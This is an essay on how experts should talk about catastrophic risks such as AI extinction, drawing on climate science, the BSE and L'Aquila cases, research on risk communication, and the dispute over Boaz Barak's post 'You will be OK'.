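In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring, because they had measured high levels of a chemical that destroys ozone. But the late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a scientist at another government agency implied that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11, the Arctic did lose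 enough ozone to form a hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

In a subtler case, the panel knew when it wrote its 2007 report that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were moving faster than its models allowed, but it had no agreed way to project this. It left out any future speeding up of the ice and published a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100, with a caveat. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the panel's scientists told Brysse and colleagues that the report's range was the best judgement possible at the time, which may be so. But a reader who skipped the caveat would have been more reassured than the panel's knowledge justified.

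Brysse and colleagues relied on a small number of comparisons that partly used the same data, so they can't say how common the bias is. Harvard researcher Alexis Berg told the fact-checking site Science Feedback that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. He was criticising a newspaper article that accused them of completely underestimating climate change. Brysse and colleagues and Berg can both be right, since projections of temperature held up better than those of ice and sea level.

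Individual scientists also say that hostility has made them careful. *The impact of controversy on the production of scientific knowledge* (2015) draws on 63 interviews with climate scientists, sceptics and others. Most of the scientists did not think sceptics had changed how they did research, but the vast majority said they had been affected themselves, most often by becoming more cautious.

### The price of a false alarm

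In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested the fear of looking foolish in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, they asked 397 Americans to imagine being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. These experts could urge society to spend $10 billion on a vaccine, money that would be wasted if the virus never came. The researchers told half the participants that the public would know who had given the warning, and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to warn was 4.56 among those who would be named and 5.25 among those who would stay anonymous.

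In another study, some participants read about a storm that was very unlikely (1%) but would kill 100 million people, and others about one that was almost certain (99%) but would kill one million. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. The same team also surveyed 500 AI researchers, who were more worried about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe danger from AI than of a likely but moderate one.

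The warnings were imaginary and the effects were modest. Even the participants who would be named leaned slightly towards speaking up. But their worry was reasonable. If Priya warned people about ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, and her estimates were perfect, about nine of the ten warnings would look like false alarms. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, consider a warning less justified when the danger doesn't occur. People blamed the warner less if she had said how unlikely the danger was. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* says the villagers should also check whether 5% was a sensible figure before they stop listening to the boy.

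The incentives are even more lopsided when the risk is extinction. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considered a physicist who privately doubted the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If the physicist spoke out and nothing happened, colleagues would laugh, but if the machine destroyed the Earth, the physicist's vindication would be "fleeting and bittersweet". By contrast, nobody could ever show an expert that she was wrong to say AI won't kill everyone. An expert who cared only about her reputation would therefore comfort people about extinction more readily than about floods.

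The philosopher Huw Price writes in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) that people who warn of new technological dangers may face disapproval both for being doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Such dangers are rare and hard to study, so anyone who raises one has to speculate, which other scientists dislike.

### Keeping calm for a living

Experts also play danger down to themselves. Head and Harada (2017), in *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain*, studied how Australian climate scientists manage their own feelings as part of their job, which is known as "emotional labour". The scientists stressed how dispassionate they were, suppressed painful emotions, made jokes and switched off when they went home. Head and Harada conclude that this suppression helped the scientists keep working, but they also think that scientists need to acknowledge and discuss such feelings.

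Calabria and Marks quote several of the thirteen people Head and Harada interviewed. One said they wouldn't be "in very good shape" if they thought about climate change all the time. Another said that anyone who gets down about the constant public attacks is "no longer a climate scientist".

A party guest who asks such a person whether we are all going to be OK is asking them to think about something they avoid thinking about outside work. An answer like "oh, we'll manage" may be as much for the scientist's benefit as the guest's. We can't tell from a sample of thirteen Australians how often this happens, and people who work on AI may cope in other ways. But this possibility is another reason a guest should not read much into an expert's calm.

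Some scientists have stopped hiding their feelings. In Islands Business' *‘We have emotions too’*, a climate scientist named Maharaj defends colleagues accused of losing their objectivity. She doesn't want scientists to "flare up into a frenzy", but says they should never hide the truth. Priya could admit to fear and still give accurate odds.

### Pressure to sound the alarm

Experts can also face pressure to alarm people. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider said he was in a "double ethical bind". As a scientist he had to tell the whole truth with all its caveats, but as a human being who wanted to reduce the danger he also needed public support, which meant getting media coverage with scary scenarios and few doubts. As Brysse and colleagues point out, he went on to say that each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and that he hoped this meant being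 both. Critics often quote the part about scary scenarios as if he were recommending exaggeration.

Priya faces a similar dilemma with Tom, except that honesty conflicts with kindness rather than with effectiveness. Exaggerating the risk might get him to write to his MP, and understating it might let him sleep, but both would achieve a good result by giving him a false belief.

Conservatives had attacked NASA scientists for being too dramatic, but in 2013 Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Moran's essay did something close to that ten years later. People who work on AI can now expect similar criticism from some audiences.

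### The dispute over "You will be OK"

Around New Year 2026, Boaz Barak posted *You will be OK* on LessWrong, a forum where many people think AI could destroy humanity. Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI. He was responding to an essay by Parv, a young writer, about turning twenty "in the probable pre-apocalypse", and to its comments, which had made him worry about the forum's younger readers.

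Barak argued that societies should prepare for catastrophes even if they are unlikely, but that individuals should not dwell on them. If you can't affect the probability X of doom, it is best to concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Americans and Russians lived through the Cold War this way, he wrote, and people put on a seat belt and then stop thinking about crashes. He expected AI to advance continuously but unevenly, so that "smart and caring" people would be needed for at least several decades. He also wrote that he could be wrong, that nobody had yet solved the problem of making AI safe, and that readers should be wary of middle-aged professors.

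Most of the early objections were about the title. One reader liked the advice but thought nobody could honestly say "you will be OK" with confidence. On 1 January Barak added a long note explaining that the title expressed both a prediction that AI would most likely improve the lives of the vast majority of people enormously and a "working hypothesis" that people should live day to day as if they would be OK. He did not mean that every reader would be OK or that a catastrophe was impossible, and he wrote that he would not trust anyone who guaranteed how AI would turn out. He offered a more accurate title, roughly that readers would most likely be OK and should spend most of their time acting on that assumption, but he kept the original.

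The prediction and the advice need different arguments. The advice to concentrate on 1 − X is as good at X = 60% as at X = 5%, provided the reader can't affect X, so it doesn't support the prediction. Another commenter wrote that "You will be OK" is a claim of fact, while most of the post defends a plan of action. Readers who took comfort from the title were relying on the prediction, which Barak argues for less than the advice. He gives some reasons for the prediction, such as the benefits of earlier technologies, but says at the start that he doesn't want to debate the probability of doom.

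Other critics said Barak had misjudged what people were afraid of. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, told him that many young people were worried about work, money and how to plan a life when experts disagree about everything. The employee said, "The uncertainty is not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem." Barak at first replied mainly about extinction, but later agreed that he had addressed only part of what worries people, "and maybe not the most important part". Stark and colleagues suspected that doctors in Leeds had similarly comforted patients before finding out what they feared.

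Barak's own position also bothered people. One young reader said that hearing this from a well-paid professor at an AI company was like watching a tsunami approach the beach while someone on a hill said all would be well. Barak replied that there is no hill when the risk is extinction, and that he was standing on two inches of sand, but he conceded that he was safer when it came to jobs. The employee of the research institute said that the same words would have been welcome from an older friend or relative, but that Barak was making millions from something that might be a terrible mistake. The physicist Adrian Kent made a related point about particle colliders in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, writing that when experts argue that an experiment should go ahead simply because the risk seems fairly low, people may reasonably take this for public relations.

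A commenter who used to work with hospice patients thought that comfort was the wrong thing to offer. They said that the patients who were most at peace had usually accepted what was coming, and that "the experts got this" was likely to lead to denial. Barak answered that the comparison was badly wrong, because he thought doom was much less likely than a hospice patient's death. If he is right about the odds, his answer is a good one, because a hospice doctor would not help a patient accept death if the patient would probably recover.

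Barak's replies were better than his title. He answered hostile comments patiently, stated his doubts and changed his mind about what people feared. But someone who saw only the four-word title in a list of posts would have thought a scientist at OpenAI had promised that things would be fine. He also made his prediction in January 2026, and AI has changed a great deal since then, so readers who find the post now cannot assume he would write the same thing today.

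### When comfort is true

Experts who refuse all comfort can mislead people too. The case for giving it goes something like this:

1. Most experts who are asked think that the person asking will probably survive.
2. The person can do little about the danger.
3. Fear is costing them something, such as sleep, a pension or the children they wanted.
4. The expert knows facts that would reduce the fear.
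5. So the expert owes them those facts, just as she would owe them bad news that they could use.

The argument is strongest when someone is more frightened than the evidence warrants. Barak points out in his note that some people mistakenly think climate change will destroy the world, and that this belief can harm their mental health and their decisions. A climate scientist who doesn't correct it because a frightened public seems more useful is dishonest in the same way as one who lets people believe the reefs are safe.

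Step 1 is false for some experts, such as Yudkowsky, who could not say it sincerely. Step 2 is only partly true, because people vote and choose careers. One of Barak's critics complained that he was telling citizens to leave the matter to others, but Barak denied this and had written that readers should hold governments and companies to account, including his own. Step 4 fails whenever the person has underestimated the danger. If Tom thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, Priya has no facts that would calm him.

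Another kind of comfort doesn't depend on the odds. Mowshowitz thinks disaster is very likely, but he tells worried readers that "Normal Life is Worth Living". He argues that a normal future might still happen and that people who haven't prepared for one will be anxious about that as well. He also says that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. He advises people not to run up debts they never expect to repay and to keep saving, partly because Americans can withdraw retirement savings early for a 10% penalty plus tax. He thinks people who want children should have them, because he would rather exist for a short time than never exist.

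In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise is less sure what will happen. She doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who wrongly expects a strange future and fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal one. She mentions that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child, given the dangers of the time. They had the child, who presumably doesn't regret it. But this is weak evidence that such parents are right, since we wouldn't hear these stories if there had been a nuclear war.

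The writer Ozy interviewed people who expect superintelligent AI soon and are calm about it. In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Matthew Gray, who has multiple sclerosis, says that he isn't very worried about the disease because he is "pretty sure the robots will kill me first". He and others had always known that they would die, so they saw AI as a much worse version of an old problem. Ozy objected that losing forty years of life would still be upsetting. A reader was not consoled either, because he had found comfort in the thought that people would remember his work after his death, and extinction would take that away too.

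Experts can therefore sincerely advise people to live normally unless disaster is certain, which makes this advice useful when they can't offer a hopeful forecast. But the listener can't learn from it how great the danger is. If Priya tells Tom to keep paying into his pension, she should add that she would give the same advice even if she were much more worried.

### Ten per cent

Tom has asked whether he will survive, though, and Priya still has to answer him. "You'll probably be fine" is true by her estimate, which gives a 90% chance that AI will not kill him. But people say the same about a mole or a job interview. Tom may also assume that anyone who saw a 10% chance of everybody dying would have mentioned it, and conclude that the chance is much smaller, perhaps 1%. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 80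 million. Tom might support quite different laws depending on which figure he believed.

Her answer also depends on what "fine" means. Suppose she sees a further 20% chance that AI will leave Tom alive but much worse off, without work or under a dictatorship. Then the chance that AI leaves him fine is 70%. She can still truthfully say he will "probably" be fine, but there is a 30% chance that he won't be. Barak and his critics talked past each other for some time because they meant different things by "OK".

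"Most of you will be fine" sounds almost the same but is worse, because it suggests a danger that would kill some people and spare the rest. Suppose there are fifty people at the party, and a disease gives each of them a separate 10% chance of dying. About five will die. It is almost certain that most will live, though the chance that all fifty will is roughly one in two hundred. If the danger is extinction, there is a 90% chance that all fifty live and a 10% chance that none do. The expected number of deaths is still five, and Tom's own chance of dying is the same, but there is no outcome in which a few guests die and the others survive to look after the dead guests' children.

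Barak opened his post by saying that "most folks" who read the forum would be OK. That wording is reasonable for jobs, since some people will find work and others won't, but poor for extinction. Barak himself said in the comments that he expects people's fates to be highly correlated.

Priya could also talk about a shorter period. If the 10% is spread evenly over fifty years, the risk is about 0.2% in any one year and 2% over the next ten. "I don't expect it this year" would be true and comforting, and that may be most of what a guest of eighty-five needs to know. But Tom asked about his children, who have the whole fifty years ahead of them. The remark would also be misleading if Priya thinks most of the risk falls in the next decade.

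Some of the sentences open to her compare as follows.

| What Priya could say | Does it match her view? | What Tom may hear |
|---|---|---|
| "You'll be fine." | No, because she can't promise it | There is nothing to worry about |
| "You'll probably be fine." | Yes, if "fine" means alive | The risk is about 1% |
| "Most of you will be fine." | No, because everyone shares one outcome | A few people will be unlucky |
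| "Nobody knows." | Yes, but it leaves out her estimate | Whatever he already believed |
| "It could kill everyone." | Yes, but it leaves out the odds | It probably will |
| "There's at most a one in ten chance that it kills everyone." | Only if 10% is the highest figure she would accept | The risk is 10% |
| "I think we'll probably survive, but I'd put the chance that it kills everyone at about one in ten." | Yes | Roughly what she believes |

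The "at most" wording causes trouble because people tend to forget that the figure is an upper limit. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson warns that if physicists say the chance of a disaster is no more than one in a billion, the public may take this for an estimate of the actual chance. The collider physicists eventually stopped giving figures, which meant they did not have to say how large a risk of destroying the planet is acceptable.

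The last wording is the best of these because it gives Tom the likely outcome and the size of the danger in one sentence, and he would have to ignore half of it to come away with the wrong idea. But "one in ten" sounds like a measurement, when it is Priya's judgement and colleagues she respects would give very different figures. She should say so if he asks where the number comes from. The wording is also grim to hear at a birthday party, so she may decide to say it only to people who seem to want an answer.

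An expert should also try to give much the same answer whatever mood she is in. Smith's book includes a professional risk analyst's calculation that the risk of human extinction by 2070 is 12.8%. Smith was "depressed as hell" in December but more hopeful by March, at first for no reason he could name and later because he had read some sceptics. He doesn't report any change in the 12.8% estimate. If he believed it, he could have told the couple at his brother's party that they would probably be all right, but that there was about a one in eight chance of human extinction by 2070.

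## When authorities reassured the public and what was learned

A minister who wrongly reassures the public can mislead a whole country, while Priya, comforting Tom at a party, can mislead only him. Official reassurance is also easier to study than the private kind, because an inquiry or a court may later publish what the minister knew at the time. In two well-documented European cases, officials offered over-reassurance, or comfort beyond what the evidence supported, about dangers that then killed people.

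### British beef

British vets identified BSE, the cattle disease that Myers's focus groups argued about, in 1986. It resembled scrapie, a sheep disease that people had lived alongside for centuries without catching. In February 1989 a working party of scientists told the government that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, according to a Health Foundation timeline. They added that if they were wrong, the implications would be extremely serious. Officials cited the report for years as though it had settled the matter. Later in 1989 the government banned the use in human food of the cattle parts most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord.

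In 1990 a cat developed a brain disease similar to BSE. No cat had been known to catch scrapie, so the reassuring comparison with sheep looked weaker. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, responded by publicly feeding his young daughter a hamburger. Sir Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, announced that beef was safe. He believed this only because slaughterhouses were supposed to be removing the dangerous parts, but he didn't say so. In a passage printed by The Telegraph, the official inquiry concluded that he "was in no position to allay that concern" about the cat. The BSE Inquiry's *Public Pronouncements by the CMO on the Human Health Implications of BSE* records that an official told him that August that a pig had been infected too.

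"Beef is safe" could mean that BSE cannot infect people, or that it might but butchers never sell the infected parts. Someone who believes the first has no reason to care whether slaughterhouses obey the rules. In 1995 inspectors found that some were leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses.

*Following that Whitehall herd instinct* (Farrar and Davis, 2000) reports that scientists had changed their view of the risk to humans by September 1994, but the assurances continued. According to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000), Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef", a remark he later called a mistake. On 20 March 1996 he told Parliament that ten people, all under 42, had a new form of CJD and had probably caught it from BSE. The agriculture minister told the House of Commons that the disease had killed 86 people by February 2001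 (Hansard, 2001).

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the inquiry, which reported in October 2000. It did not accuse the government of lying, but found that the "campaign of reassurance" was a mistake by ministers and civil servants who sincerely thought the risk remote and wanted to prevent a panic. The aim had been "sedation", a word that the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* used in its opening sentence. The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances* highlighted the inquiry's criticism of officials for not trusting the public to stay calm.

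According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government failed to tell people that the new research had made infection seem more likely. It had not hidden the research, but the facts were in scientific journals, which few people read. The government's statements had given the impression that BSE could not pass to humans at all, which was a significant reason why people felt betrayed in 1996.

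Sir Kenneth Calman, who succeeded Acheson, defended the word "safe". FWi's *Safe beef `did not mean zero risk* (1998) reports that he told the inquiry he had meant a negligible risk rather than none, since we call a driver safe without meaning that he will never have an accident. The final figures support him more than one might expect. Britain, which then had about 58 million people, has recorded 178 deaths from the new form of CJD, or three in a million. By comparison, more than 5,000 people died on British roads in 1990 alone.

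But Calman could not have known that the danger would turn out to be small. As late as 2000, the epidemiologist Azra Ghani and her colleagues, writing in *Nature*, could not rule out 136,000 deaths. A government that calls a danger negligible when it might kill that many people has over-reassured the public, even if the danger later turns out to be small. Shoppers who knew that "safe" meant "probably safe, if the slaughterhouses do their job" could have chosen to avoid beef.

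The inquiry concluded that "Uncertainty can justify action", The Independent reported, and that advisers should not understate a risk to keep the public calm. Britain's new Food Standards Agency promised to be open about its doubts. "And when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so", its chairman said, according to Just Food.

### The earthquake at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes began shaking the Italian town of L'Aquila in October 2008. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed that he could predict a large one by measuring radon gas, a method seismologists considered useless. The government sent a panel of experts, the Major Risks Committee, to meet in the town on 31 March 2009. By then there had been more than 400 tremors in four months, Milasin (2011) reports. Lucibella, writing for the American Physical Society, says the committee met essentially to debunk Giuliani.

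Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, gave his best-known interview before the meeting. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* reports that he said the tremors posed no danger and that the scientific community had called the situation "favourable" because the fault was discharging energy. When a journalist asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

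People often run his remarks together with those of the scientists, which differed a good deal.

| Who spoke, and where | What they said | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| De Bernardinis, on television before the meeting | There is no danger, and the tremors are releasing energy | The tremors were not making a large earthquake less likely |
| The committee, in the meeting | There is a 1–2% chance that the tremors will lead to a devastating earthquake, and radon can't predict one | The committee issued no formal written statement |
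| Committee members, in interviews | Nobody can predict earthquakes, and months of small tremors are not unusual | Both points are true, but listeners could take "unpredictable" to mean "unlikely" |

Small tremors release too little energy for the energy theory to hold. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one a whole magnitude smaller. It would take nearly 90,000 tremors of magnitude 3 to release as much energy as a single earthquake of magnitude 6.3, and L'Aquila had felt a few hundred tremors.

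People could have found the committee's own figure either comforting or alarming. A 1% chance of disaster means a 99% chance of no disaster. But large earthquakes had wrecked L'Aquila in 1461 and 1703, and if one comes every 250 years or so, the chance in an ordinary month is about one in 3,000. A 1% chance over the following month would have made that month about thirty times as dangerous as usual, which people in old stone houses might have wanted to know.

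A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. Some local families customarily spent the night outside after a strong tremor, in the car or the square. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, arguing that official reassurance had persuaded at least 29 of the dead to stay indoors. Italy's national geophysics institute protested in a letter that nobody has a reliable way to predict earthquakes in the short term, as Physics World reported. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison for giving "inexact, incomplete and contradictory" information, according to PreventionWeb's *L'Aquila quake*.

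In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's punishment to a suspended sentence of two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. Unlike the first court, the appeal judges distinguished what the scientists had concluded from what De Bernardinis had told the public.

Many scientists saw the trial as an attack on seismology. Science in the net's *Risk communication, Anglo-Saxon lessons* explains that the American risk writer David Ropeik disagreed. He thought the case was about whether seven people had communicated a risk properly, not whether they could predict an earthquake. This describes the charge fairly, but it doesn't follow that poor communication deserves prison. De Bernardinis spoke before the meeting, so he can't have been distorting its conclusions. The scientists are more open to criticism for not giving the public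 a clear written correction in the six days that followed.

*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, a study of the trial documents, blames inadequate disaster governance more broadly. Italy later reorganised the committee. An Italian geologist told Scienza in rete that many seismologists had changed how they discuss their findings, partly from fear and partly because they no longer knew who was supposed to tell the public what.

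In both cases, people could partly avoid the danger themselves, by eating chicken or sleeping in a car, so false comfort could get them killed. Tom has no such option if AI goes wrong, so a false "you'll be fine" from Priya is less likely to lead to his death.

### Sandman, Lanard and the seesaw

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, and Jody Lanard, a psychiatrist who works with him, have spent years trying to persuade officials to stop over-reassuring the public. AIHA's *Alerting and Reassuring* quotes a summary in which Sandman calls over-reassurance a "virtually universal problem." After a few Ebola cases in the United States in 2014, he and Lanard advised officials to acknowledge uncertainty, worry less about panic, and avoid over-reassuring the public or ridiculing people who overreact.

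They also recommend sharing the dilemma, which means telling the public about a hard choice instead of announcing the answer. At L'Aquila an official could have said: "There is probably no large earthquake coming, but the risk is higher than usual. We don't want to empty the town for a 1% chance. If your house is old and you would sleep better outside, we understand, and the sports hall is open." Residents would then have known roughly what the committee knew, and those in the weakest buildings could have decided for themselves.

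Sandman's best-known idea is the seesaw. He thinks people who are ambivalent about a danger tend to take the side opposite the speaker's. If an official sounds confident, they dwell on their doubts, and if the official sounds worried, they begin to think the official is overreacting. An official who wants to calm people should therefore give them reassuring facts without sounding very confident.

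A week after the attacks of September 2001, Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, announced that the air in New York was safe to breathe. Sandman believes this made New Yorkers more alarmed. After a nuclear accident, by contrast, health officials took their time before declaring that local milk contained no dangerous radioactive iodine. By then the public had already decided that the milk was fine and was "calmly waiting for worrywart health officials to catch up" (Sandman, 2007).

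New Yorkers could see the smoking ruins and might have grown more alarmed whatever Whitman said. Sandman was still offering advice in May 2026, when a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship was in the news. Sandman (2026) collects his emails to a CNN reporter, whose article used "calm-mongering" for officials who reassured people too quickly.

If the seesaw effect occurs in private conversation, Priya's "we'll be fine" should prompt an undecided Tom to list reasons for worry. If she says we are in real trouble, he will remind her about nuclear weapons, as he did at the party. But people in recorded conversations often agree instead, as Dorrinne did at once when told that things always work out for the best. The two findings may apply to different people. A guest who wants to change the subject will agree with almost anything, while one who is undecided and still curious may argue.

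Putting on a worried voice to calm somebody down is also somewhat dishonest. Sandman's better option is to stand in the middle of the seesaw and tell people there are good arguments on both sides. Priya would be doing roughly this if she told Tom both the likely outcome and the odds of extinction.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the seesaw directly. The closest evidence comes from *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), in which William Miller and his colleagues compared two styles of counselling for problem drinkers. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. This fits the seesaw, because many drinkers are ambivalent about stopping, but therapists may also have argued more with the clients who were doing worst. *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace* (2014), by Boaz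 Hameiri and colleagues, found that Israelis became more conciliatory after watching video clips that took their own views on the conflict with the Palestinians to absurd lengths. Sandman's theory doesn't predict this, since he says that people with firm opinions will agree with a speaker who shares them. The seesaw is a plausible guess from an experienced consultant, but the evidence is too weak for Priya to rely on it to calm a frightened guest.

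### When the alarm does the harm

Officials sometimes have good reason to fear alarming people. In October 1995, five months before Dorrell's announcement about BSE, a British drug safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk did double, from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women heard only "doubled" and stopped taking the pill. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), give an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Pregnancy also carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did.

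The Italian officials had a similar worry about Giuliani. If the committee's estimate was right, a town that evacuated for every such swarm of tremors would do so 50 to 100 times for each devastating earthquake, and most people would stay home by the tenth evacuation.

Sandman accepts that reassurance is sometimes right. In a passage quoted in AIHA's *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, he describes his job as alerting people who are too apathetic, calming those who are too frightened, and helping people bear a serious risk when their fear is justified. A doctor who knows a lump is harmless should say so plainly, because hedging would frighten the patient for no reason.

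His followers sometimes lean too far towards caution. NWCPHP's *Don't Over Reassure*, a training page for public health workers, says that people forgive an early estimate of victims more easily if the number later falls than if it rises. Even if so, an official who announces 200 deaths while expecting 100 is also misleading people. Ministers who had just defended a misleadingly comforting estimate would find it hard to object to a misleadingly frightening one.

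### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) that admitting uncertainty about a figure only slightly reduced people's trust in the figure and its source. Ministers who hide uncertainty often assume that people would stop trusting them if they admitted it. The study included 5,780 participants in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, either alone, with a range of possible values, or with a sentence warning that it could be somewhat higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty in both forms, but the vague sentence caused most of the drop in trust, so officials should give a range when they have one.

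Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues compared vague reassurance with open disclosure in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), an experiment with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring text about a vaccine, and others read an open account of its good or bad features. Those who read about the bad features were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust.

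Health officials can't dismiss the drop in willingness to get vaccinated, because unvaccinated people may die. A government that cared only about this month's vaccination figures would have a reason to leave out bad news, but the public would be less likely to believe it the next time it needed them to.

In *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested a situation closer to what happened with BSE. They gave a few hundred British adults either a confident announcement about a vaccine or one that admitted uncertainty, then showed them information that conflicted with it. The conflicting information harmed their views of the vaccine more when the announcement had been confident. But the participants saw both messages in one sitting, whereas the British public had heard for years that beef was safe and had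 fed it to their children.

Admitting that experts disagree may do more harm than giving a range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, 2020) found that technical uncertainty, such as error ranges, usually had no effect or a good one, while disagreement among experts tended to have bad effects. This matters more for AI than for climate change, because if Priya tells Tom how much her colleagues disagree, he may conclude that none of them knows anything.

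### Encryption in late 2026

Computers protect bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. Large quantum computers could solve some of the problems in use today, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published replacements based on mathematical structures called lattices. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic told a group of cryptographers that one of its models had found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that the widely used RSA system had been broken.

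The cryptographers published their answer on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack takes vastly more computation against the NIST standards than older attacks that were already impractical. Even against the weakest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits. Anthropic also reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the less structured ones.

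The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems, choose the highest security level they can, combine different kinds of encryption, and make sure they can replace any one of them quickly. A worried reader learns from this why there is no emergency, what might change that, and what to do in the meantime, none of which Acheson's statement about beef explained.

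On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It gave no reasons. It also had an interest in the answer because the standards were its own, much as Britain's agriculture ministry had vouched for beef while also looking after farmers. But the cryptographers had published an assessment that outsiders could check. NIST also urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the new systems, and called for a fresh look at earlier projections because AI is advancing so fast.

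In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, an essay published that day, Knodel (2026) complained that the rumours had made the situation seem catastrophic. She argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The cryptographers did need time to check the results, but while they were silent the public had only the rumours to rely on.

It also became harder to call the alarm needless after the US National Security Agency warned of separate discoveries affecting encryption already in use and urged a faster switch to the new systems. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, writes that he was taken aback because the replacements are themselves fairly new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse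 of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was real but that "there is no immediate threat". Whitehouse said the public should not worry about their bank accounts, he expected only national security services to be able to exploit the weakness, and organisations must still meet their deadlines for replacing old systems. He would not say which algorithms were affected, which may well be wise, but it means people have to take his word for the rest.

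## What hope, fear and comfort do to worry and action

Comforting someone who is worried about AI may make them less likely to write to their MP. Frightening them may prompt them to write, or it may convince them that acting is hopeless. Campaigners disagree about which effect is more likely, so some refuse to offer comfort while others end their talks with good news. Researchers have tested both approaches with articles and videos about climate change, AI and ordinary health risks. They have rarely tested personal reassurance, such as a friend saying "you'll be fine", so most of the evidence on comfort comes from messages of hope or progress.

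### Dealing with the danger or with the fear

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the American communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a widely used explanation of why warnings succeed or fail. A person who hears a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they then judge efficacy, or whether the recommended action would work and whether they can take it.

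When people see a large threat and think they can do something about it, they deal with the danger. If they see no remedy, they deal with their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the expert is exaggerating. A tenant who learns that her boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide can buy a £20 alarm and call an engineer, so she probably will. If she learns that the whole building might collapse, and she can't afford to move, she may tell herself that the surveyor is exaggerating.

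The same warning can therefore work on one audience and fail with another. Training material from The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development, gives the example of a message that describes a danger of smoking but no way to quit. This message will probably work on non-smokers, who only have to keep not smoking, and fail with smokers. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a guide from an American university consortium, adds that health messages of this kind can backfire.

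In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), Witte applied the model to environmental as well as health risks. But one person can do much less about the climate than about their own smoking. *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues, 2019) points out that with a problem this large, it also matters whether people expect governments and others to act successfully on their behalf.

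In Witte's terms, asking for reassurance is often a way of dealing with the fear. Two kinds of comfort might both make Tom feel better but could affect action in opposite ways. Telling him "It probably won't happen" makes the threat look smaller and gives him less reason to act. Telling him "Some of the safety work is going well, and your MP does read letters" raises efficacy without making the threat look smaller.

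### How much frightening people achieves

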